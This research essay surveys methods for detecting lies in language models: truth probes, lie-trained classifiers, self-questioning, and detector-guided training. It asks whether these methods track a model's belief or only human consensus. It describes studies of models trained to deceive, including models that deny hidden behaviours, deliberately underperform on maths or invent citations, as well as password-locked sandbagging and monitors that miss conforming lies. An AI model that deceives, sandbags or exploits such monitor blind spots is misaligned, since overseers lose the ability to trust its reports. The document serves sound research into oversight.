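A probe trained on the first task in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on the second, and on sentences with "not". It did not carry over to counting, except on lists of two cities, probably because the model can treat "exactly 2" as "both". Performance fell once the list had three cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on two operations had AUROCs below 0.65 on three operations.

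These failures could have different causes, with different consequences for lie detection. The model may not have worked out the answer as it read the statement, in which case it has no belief to contradict and the probe isn't missing a lie. Or it may have worked out the answer and represented it along a different direction, in which case the probe would miss a lie. The 0.82 supports the second explanation for five-city lists, though a newly trained probe may partly exploit quirks of the task, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't check what the models would have answered, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

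Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, so that the model had to judge them. The new truth direction was almost at right angles to the old one, and the old probe performed much worse at some layers. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore need retraining before it can monitor a model that is answering questions.

One result supports the idea that a probe trained on questions people can answer will work on questions they cannot. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual recall tasks, which share no subject matter with arithmetic. This means the model represents the correctness of a computed result and the truth of a remembered fact in at least partly the same way.

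The limits may also shrink as models improve. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but passed on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. Poulis and colleagues tested nothing larger than 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of the same trouble with counting today's best models have.

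### Popular facts and obscure ones

Truth signals may also differ between facts that are equally easy to state. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's own answer is wrong, in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They blocked information from passing from a question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", to everything after them. The probe's prediction flipped in some cases and hardly changed in others.

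They then deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer. Where the probe's verdict had not changed before, it again stayed much the same, so in those cases it depended on the answer alone.

The first group contained more questions about well-known subjects than the second, and the models answered it more accurately. Luo and colleagues conclude that when a model knows a fact, the truth signal depends on how the answer relates to the question, and that when it doesn't, the probe relies on patterns in the answer. Those patterns can help when the answer is long, since it may restate the question or contradict itself. But if the whole answer is "Columbia" and the probe would give the same verdict for any question, that verdict can't depend on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

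This is a problem when people use a probe where they can't check it, because its scores look the same in both cases. Luo and colleagues found a partial remedy. They could use a second probe to identify from the activations which kind of signal was involved, and combining probes specialised for each kind improved error detection by up to 10%. A monitor could use the second probe to discard verdicts that don't depend on the question.

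The models did not know most of the obscure facts in these datasets. A model that outperformed people would know facts that are obscure to people, and these datasets don't show how a probe would treat those facts.

### What a model could know that people don't

A fact that a model has memorized was in its training text, so usually some person wrote it down. Memorized facts can still contradict a consensus. For example, a model might have memorized one doctor's forgotten report that antibiotics cure ulcers. But if nobody has ever known a fact, the model must have derived it by calculation, by combining scattered reports or by finding a pattern in unanalysed data. A table that nobody has read supplies only measurements, and the model has to infer what they mean.

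So the knowledge people would most want a truth probe for is mostly the computed kind, on which Poulis and colleagues' probes did worst. Settling a research problem also takes more computation than the single pass through the model's layers that produces the activations at the end of a statement. The model has to write out its reasoning over thousands of words, so its conclusion follows a long text that argues for it. Slocum and colleagues' probe tended to mark false claims as true after persuasive text of that sort. A high score at the end of a long argument could mean that the model has established the result, or only that the text argues for it.

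Computed knowledge can become remembered knowledge if developers train the next model on the results. A probe might then read it more easily, but by then the results are written down and people can learn them too.

### New mathematics as a test

Computers have recently produced some mathematical results that people didn't know, and these results can be labeled without relying on human agreement. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

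In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs left no step unproved. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

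Checking has not kept up. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That would be roughly 156 results if each family has one main result. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and a construction in two papers that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

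Lean checks a formal statement, but a probe is given an English one, so a Lean proof justifies labeling the English sentence "true" only if the two mean the same thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, that OpenAI released in September with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, so the result probably still holds.

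All the mathematics in the probing experiments described so far had answers that people already knew. To use new theorems instead, researchers would take a model whose training data end before the announcement, fit a probe on simple facts, and score each theorem and its negation. If the model has worked out the answer, the predictions depend on what mathematicians expected beforehand:

| Expert opinion before the proof | Truth-tracking probe | Acceptance-tracking probe |
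|---|---|---|
| Expected the theorem to be true | true | true |
| Expected it to be false | true | false |
| Had no view | true | no reliable answer |

The top row is useless for this purpose, and it probably contains most of the famous results. For example, one manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. Most mathematicians believe the hypothesis, so a probe that tracks their opinion would mark the claim as true regardless of the proof.

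The second row requires true statements that the relevant experts rejected until a known date. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any algorithm for a certain logic problem needs time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Hindustan Times describes the hypothesis as long assumed to be true. OpenAI has released the disproof, and experts have begun to work through it. If it holds up, "The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false" is one such statement.

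There may be few machine-checked results that went against expert opinion. If 5% of the roughly 156 results did, there would be only eight cases to test. Suppose noise made a probe that tracks acceptance score the truth higher in 20% of cases. It would still do so in at least four of the eight about 6% of the time. With 20 cases, it would do so in at least ten about 0.3% of the time.

The bottom row is probably the largest. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. A probe has no existing opinion to follow on such questions, but experienced mathematicians can often guess the answer to a new question, and a model may have learned to make the same guess. To control for this, researchers could ask mathematicians to guess before they see the proofs, then look only at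 the questions where the guesses were wrong or evenly split.

The hardest requirement to meet is evidence that the model knows the answer. The model behind the October manuscripts is surely the most likely to know it, but only OpenAI can read that model's activations. Outsiders would need an open model that can follow the proofs, even if it could not have found them. They could give it a proof with the final statement removed and ask questions it could answer only if it had understood the argument.

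The withdrawn manuscripts suggest a way to control for persuasive text. Researchers could give the model a valid proof and a copy made invalid by a changed sign, then score the same conclusion after each. A probe that responds to supporting text would give the conclusion about the same score both times. If the score doesn't fall after the invalid proof even though the model can point out the error when asked, the probe is not measuring what the model has worked out.

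Success would show that a probe carries over to new results in mathematics, but not necessarily to questions such as what causes ulcers, where no computer can check the inference from patient records to a bacterium as the cause.

### Training on a description of the evaluator

In August 2026, Harris and colleagues proposed evaluation-conditioned training, another way to deal with imperfect labels. Each training example includes a description of its evaluator, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope the model behaves accordingly. Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to draw on what a model already understands about an ideal evaluator, and they connect it to the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator.

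In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four political positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with the position named in each prompt. They then asked for articles under a new label, "unbiased", and had another model compare how the trained model treated opposing sides. The trained model treated them even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. When they shuffled the labels, the improvement disappeared.

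Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%. The labels therefore limited the damage from biased data but didn't add anything the model lacked at the start. "Unbiased" also falls between the positions in the training data, whereas an evaluator who knows more than anyone alive is outside their range.

The second experiment does test the model outside its training range. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Calling a wrong answer "incorrect" earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned s, a measure of how easily the evaluator is misled. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with s stated as 0%, meaning that the evaluator gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

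| | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs with correct labels, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as the original model.

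The reward formula makes the test less demanding than it sounds. Honesty about a wrong sum earns more reward than agreement whenever s is below 1, which was true of half the training examples. Without labels, the model can only go by the average s, which is exactly 1, so honesty and agreement earn the same reward. With labels, it can learn that honesty earns more when the percentage is low, and 0% continues that pattern. The evaluators could all add, so the model never needed to know more than they did.

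Developers could apply the idea to the consensus problem, but they would need a reporter that can take a description as input, such as an activation oracle, because a linear probe cannot. They could train it on answers labelled with descriptions such as "a member of the public in 1950" or "a stomach specialist in 1980", and then ask for the answer of someone who has drawn every conclusion that the evidence supports. Unlike ordinary probe data, the training data would include questions on which evaluators disagree, with each mistaken answer labelled by the kind of person who gave it.

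Harris and colleagues discuss an objection that is especially relevant here: a model may treat the description of an ideal evaluator as a clue to which real evaluator is involved. No real evaluator matches the ideal one, so the reporter might answer as the best actual specialist would. They think a model would take even a hypothetical description somewhat seriously, but are uncertain. The Alignment Research Center had raised much the same worry about training on ever more careful judges.

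The models with a cutoff date from the ulcer example could test this. Researchers would take the model whose text ends in 1988 and whose predictions about antibiotics show that it has inferred the cause of ulcers, and train the reporter only on evaluators up to 1980. If the reporter's output under the label for the ideal evaluator were stress, it would have extrapolated only to a better-read specialist of the period.

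## Can lies be detected without knowing the truth?

A lie is a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it asserts, so a lie detector may not need to know the facts. In the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) defined lying by the model's belief for this reason. They argue that lies are exactly the false statements that someone could in principle recognise as false using only access to the model. If a detector could detect the conflict directly, it would work on questions that people can't answer, and its results wouldn't depend on what people accept as true.

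### Three ways to look for the conflict

| Detector | How it works | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A truth probe scores what the model asserts, and a low score raises an alarm | true and false statements |
| Lie-trained classifier | A classifier reads the activations for signs of lying | examples of lying and honesty |
| Follow-up question | Someone asks the model about its answer, then uses the reply or the activations behind it | nothing, or examples of lying |

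If the comparison detector's truth probe tracks acceptance, the detector misses lies that agree with the consensus and flags honest dissent. Lie-trained classifiers and follow-up questions don't use a truth probe, so they could have the same problem only for some other reason.

Truth signals cannot detect deception by true statements. In the US case Bronston v. United States, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it implied that he had had none himself, which was false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested truth probes for three small models on 97 questions, each with a lie, an honest answer and a misleading answer that was not false. Probes trained on plain statements flagged 79–84% of the lies, 47–57% of the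 misleading answers and 18–28% of the honest ones. A perfect truth signal would have flagged none of the misleading answers, so the probes were responding to something other than truth. Training on short dialogues raised the rate for misleading answers to 64–82%. Berger suggests looking instead for what the model represents about its listener's beliefs.

### How consensus can return through the training examples

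Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a common way to build lie-trained classifiers. A model receives a simple fact to state, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. One system prompt tells it to pretend to be an honest person, and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The classifier learns to identify from the model's activations which prompt it received. The classifier doesn't get activations from the last five tokens of the statement, so its input may cover "The blue whale is the" but not the rest of the sentence.

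The words are the same under both prompts, so the classifier can't predict the label from whether they are true or whether people accept them. It has to rely on what the prompt changed, which Natarajan and colleagues interpret as the model's intention. They trained 2,000 classifiers on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

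A detector trained to recognize the intention to deceive could still track human consensus. A model told to deceive people about whales is preparing to contradict both its own belief and what everyone accepts. Both descriptions fit every training example, because the model and the public agree on the facts used.

A simplified calculation shows how many exceptions the training data would need. Suppose an activation contains a vector u whenever the model contradicts its own belief, and a vector v at right angles to u whenever it contradicts the consensus. Let q be the share of training cases in which the model's belief differs from the consensus, and assume q is the same for lies and honest answers.

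- A share q of the lies agree with the consensus, so they contain only u. The other lies contain u + v.
- A share q of the honest answers are dissent, so they contain only v. The other honest answers contain neither.

The average lie is then u + (1 − q)v and the average honest answer is qv. A difference-of-means classifier learns the direction

w = u + (1 − 2q)v

If u has length 1 and v has length 2, a lie that agrees with the consensus gets a score of 1, and honest dissent gets a score of 4(1 − 2q).

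| Share of cases where belief and consensus differ, q | Conforming lie | Honest dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

Honest dissent looks more like a lie than a real lie does until q passes 3/8. Logistic regression might need far fewer exceptions, because it adjusts to the examples it gets wrong instead of averaging over all examples. But when q = 0, the training data give no method a basis for choosing u over v.

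In practice, q is probably close to zero. Researchers can label an answer as a lie only if they know what the model believes, and they are most confident about that when everyone believes the same thing. The training sets in the studies below include school science questions and questions about which country a famous city is in.

Training on lies about private matters helps a little. If a model misreports what a software tool returned earlier in the conversation, it contradicts something it has clear evidence for and the public has no view on, so the lie contains u without v. In the simplified picture, private cases would have to make up three quarters of the training examples before conforming lies scored above honest dissent, because none of the honest answers in those cases is dissent. A classifier trained on them could also learn a different shortcut, detecting contradictions of the preceding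 text.

Natarajan and colleagues also found that a classifier's ability to detect lies can depend on the prompts used to train it. On questions from the MASK benchmark in which models are pressured to misstate facts they know, a classifier trained with the default prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, which is below chance, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A classifier trained with prompts about being dishonest under pressure reached 0.697. That figure is optimistic because they chose the best prompts for each test after seeing the results. Still, the difference suggests that these activations don't contain a single signal for lying that works everywhere.

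### Checking that a model believes what it denies

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, June 2026) examines a problem that affects every test of a lie detector. Researchers often train a model to deny something and then count its denials as lies. The model may instead have come to believe the denial, or learned to give it by reflex with no sense that it is false.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself proved unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never been trained to have, the ordinary Llama model reported having them on 17.5–20% of questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

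They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning. Some treat every user as a woman and others treat every user as a man, but they deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately get maths questions wrong in English, or invent citations in answers about AI safety, and deny it.

To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested the gender and maths models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, someone asks for "I went to the bakery" in French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models based on the newer Qwen version used the gender they had been trained to assume in 78% of such cases, compared with 60% for those based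 on the older version. On 94% of new maths problems, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

They then compared detectors on these models and on a simpler test that used system prompts to instruct ordinary models to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
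|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (honest and deceptive prompts) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe (activations at the reply to "did you lie?") | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Another language model, given the written reasoning, detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Comparing this score with those of the other detectors is unfair to them, because the test included only lies whose reasoning revealed the lying model's belief.

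Part of the drop comes from the alarm threshold. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests raised an alarm. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but it was almost useless at that threshold. In October, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on most of these models, using probes trained on a larger and more varied set of falsehoods.

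The gender models provide some indirect evidence about consensus. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about which country a famous city is in, where a false answer contradicts both the model's belief and common knowledge. Nobody outside the conversation has a view on the user's gender, yet when a system prompt stated the gender and told an ordinary model to deny knowing it, the probe detected the denials with an AUROC of at least 0.90. The probe was evidently not just detecting contradictions of well-known facts. It might have been detecting the instruction to lie or a contradiction of the prompt, and its performance did fall when the behavior came from training instead of a prompt.

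Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their method. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have detected the lie in some other way. Any test built like this contains only lies that some other method can detect, so it may make detectors look better than they are.

Lies that agree with the consensus make the circularity worse. In the trivia test, a model counted as believing the right answer if it gave that answer when nothing in the prompt encouraged it to lie. Suppose a model represents a bacterium as the cause of ulcers but always answers "stress" because people expect that answer. It would answer "stress" even under a neutral prompt, so researchers who relied on this check would conclude that it believes stress is the cause and label its lie as honest.

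### Asking the model about its own answer

Wang and colleagues tested in five settings whether a model could identify its own lies without being given the right answers. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want the information for something harmful, but otherwise answered the same questions correctly. In another, they trained the model to follow instructions written in a cipher and to deny knowing what they said. The other three used a model that solved maths problems properly only if the prompt contained a password, a model with a hidden goal, and questions from MASK.

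For the simplest detector, Wang and colleagues quoted a conversation back to the model that had produced it and asked it to score, from 1 to 100, whether the conversation contained anything inaccurate. This detector had an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method first trained the model on unrelated examples of honest confessions and then told it to answer in an "honest-only" mode, which raised the average to 0.88.

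Probes did worse. Wang and colleagues call them truth probes, but the ones they describe in detail were trained on honest and dishonest responses, so they belong with the classifiers trained on lies. Probes of this kind had earlier reached an AUROC of 0.964 on Llama 3.3 70B in a role-play test. A similar set-up reached 0.696 on Claude Haiku 3.5, and 0.816 at best when it used only the last token. Wang and colleagues stopped pursuing the approach after poor results on MASK and the model with a hidden goal, but they caution that a more dedicated effort might have done better.

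A model that lies in one conversation can expose the lie in another because, in most of these settings, its reason to lie came from the original situation, such as talking to a user with harmful plans. That reason no longer applies when the model is asked to check a quoted conversation. Wang and colleagues add that they hadn't trained the models to defend their lies in different contexts, so a model that lies more consistently could be harder to catch.

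A model that lies to match the consensus might also lie when asked whether its answers are accurate. If it learned from human ratings to give answers that people agree with, it has the same reason to call those answers accurate. The standard prompt also asked whether a response contained "factually inaccurate statements", not whether the model believed what it had said. A model could reasonably answer by reporting what reference works say, and it would then flag honest dissent and pass lies that match the consensus, as an acceptance probe does.

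"Did you believe what you wrote?" would at least be the right question to ask a model. But a model trained for approval may have learned which answer people like to hear. Training it on confessions doesn't clearly fix this, because the people or models writing the confessions have to know which statements were lies.

### Lies that agree with somebody's consensus

Some models developed in China repeat the government's position on sensitive topics even when they appear to have the correct information. Their false answers are the closest available natural examples of lies that a group accepts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) collected 90 questions on such topics, with factual answers. Qwen3, for example, usually gives false answers about the Uyghurs but sometimes answers truthfully, which suggests that it has the correct information. When researchers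 asked censored models to classify their own responses, the models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions to test probes trained on about 153,000 conversations. About half of the conversations contained a false statement, which contradicted either something earlier in the conversation or a very well-known fact. The training labels did not depend on finding out what a particular model privately believed.

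Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship, labeled the new answers. An answer counted as deceptive if Haiku scored it above 90 out of 100 for falsehood and as honest if the score was below 10. Answers in between were discarded. On all but the smallest of the six models, all four types of probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Discarding the intermediate answers made the task easier, so these figures would probably be lower on a full range of responses.

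What the probes were reading is less clear, because several explanations predict the same success.

| What the probe might detect | Would it flag the official position? |
|---|---|
| A conflict with the model's own belief | yes |
| A conflict with what most of the training text treats as true | yes, if most of that text rejects the position |
| A conflict with the Chinese government's position | no |
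| The style of an official statement | yes |

The result rules out the third explanation, so a probe doesn't automatically label as true whatever the government behind a falsehood accepts. It doesn't rule out the second, because these models learned from text in many languages, and the account they represent as generally accepted may well be the one found outside China, which Haiku also used for its labels. To separate the first two explanations, researchers would need a falsehood that most of the training text supports but the model represents as false.

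Another test by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to that, because its labels don't depend on which answer is correct. They gave models multiple-choice exam questions and kept those on which a model chose the same letter ten times out of ten, taking that letter as the model's belief. Then they added an answer key as a hint, which sometimes made the model switch letters. They counted a switched answer as deceptive and an unswitched one as honest. They appended the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the replies "yes" and "no".

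For Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the most complex probe separated switched from unswitched answers almost perfectly. So did simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that the key had mattered. On three of the smaller models tested, the probe did better than this self-report.

For these questions, a lie can be objectively true. Suppose a model consistently gets 60 of 600 questions wrong, and the answer key names at random one of the three letters the model didn't choose. The key would name the correct letter on about 20 of the 60. If the model switched to that letter, it would assert the accepted answer while believing something else, which is a conforming lie. If it kept its own answer on any of the 60, it would honestly contradict the accepted one.

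These cases could test detectors for the consensus problem without a model that knows more than people, because a detector that tracks what people accept also errs when the model is the one that is wrong. Twenty conforming lies should be enough to notice a detector that misses most of them. But they would make up only about 3% of the switched answers, so the overall AUROC could stay very high even if the detector got every one of them wrong.

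Even if the probe scored well on these cases, it might be detecting that the model used the answer key, rather than that it disbelieved its answer. A model that found the key convincing would also have used it, but it wouldn't be lying. Researchers could test whether the key convinced the model by asking it the same question again later, without the key.

### If the detector shapes training

A detector's errors matter more if developers use it to train a model, because the model then learns from them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) studies a procedure called SOLiD, in which a lie detector decides who rates each answer. The detector is a linear probe trained on truthful and deceptive responses. An expensive, reliable reviewer rates the answers it flags, and a cheap reviewer, who tends to believe plausible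 lies, rates the rest. A model then learns from the ratings which answers to prefer.

The team simulated the reviewers with fixed rewards. A truthful answer earns 1, a lie that the detector misses earns 2, and a lie that it flags earns −1. If a truthful answer has reward R_t and a lie has reward R_d, the probability that the truthful one wins the comparison is

e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d))

In a cheaper version, called SOLiD-Defer, there is no expensive reviewer, and every flagged answer earns −1 whether or not it is true.

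The study didn't include honest dissent, but its rewards show how an honest answer would compare with a lie that agrees with the consensus when people are wrong and the model knows the right answer.

| Detector | Reward for honest dissent | Reward for conforming lie | Honest answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Tracks the model's belief | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| Tracks acceptance, and a reviewer who knows the truth checks flagged answers | 1 | 2 | 27% |
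| Tracks acceptance, with no reviewer | −1 | 2 | 5% |

With a reviewer who knows the truth, the acceptance-tracking detector does no harm on this question, but it doesn't help either, because the lie never reaches the reviewer. Without such a reviewer, it is worse than having no detector. A reviewer who shares the public's mistake would presumably reject the flagged dissent, which gives the same result as the bottom row. Training would then penalize the model for saying what it believes but not for telling a lie that matches public opinion.

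SOLiD was tested only on lies that a reader could identify from the conversation, such as concealing a fact stated in the system prompt. On these lies, it worked better with larger models. When the detector's threshold was set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies fell from 34% of the trained model's responses for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion.

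False alarms depended heavily on whether the detector was trained on data similar to the test data. When the detector caught 90% of lies, it flagged under 3% of truthful answers from models above 1 billion parameters if the training data matched, but over 30% of those from Qwen models if it was trained on MASK instead. False alarms were also common when the training responses came from other models. At the strictest settings, a detector trained this way flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter model's own truthful responses.

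These results show that a detector can flag large numbers of truthful answers merely because they are unfamiliar. That would penalise honest dissent on questions people can't answer, which would be unlike almost anything in the detector's training data. The results don't show that a detector would flag dissent because it contradicts the consensus.

With the detector trained on MASK, SOLiD-Defer had a false alarm rate of up to about 50% on the 8-billion-parameter model, yet the team found no loss of performance. This looks reassuring, and the rewards may explain why it happened. If the detector flags nearly every lie and a random half of the truthful answers, a truthful answer wins 88% of the time when it isn't flagged and 50% of the time when it is. That averages 69%, so training still favours truthful answers.

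The calculation depends on false alarms being random. On questions where the public is mistaken, a detector that tracks acceptance would always flag the honest answer and never flag the conforming lie, so its errors would not average out. The usual measure of success might not reveal these errors, because the team had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models' responses were deceptive, and a judge that shared the public's mistake would classify the conforming lie as truthful.
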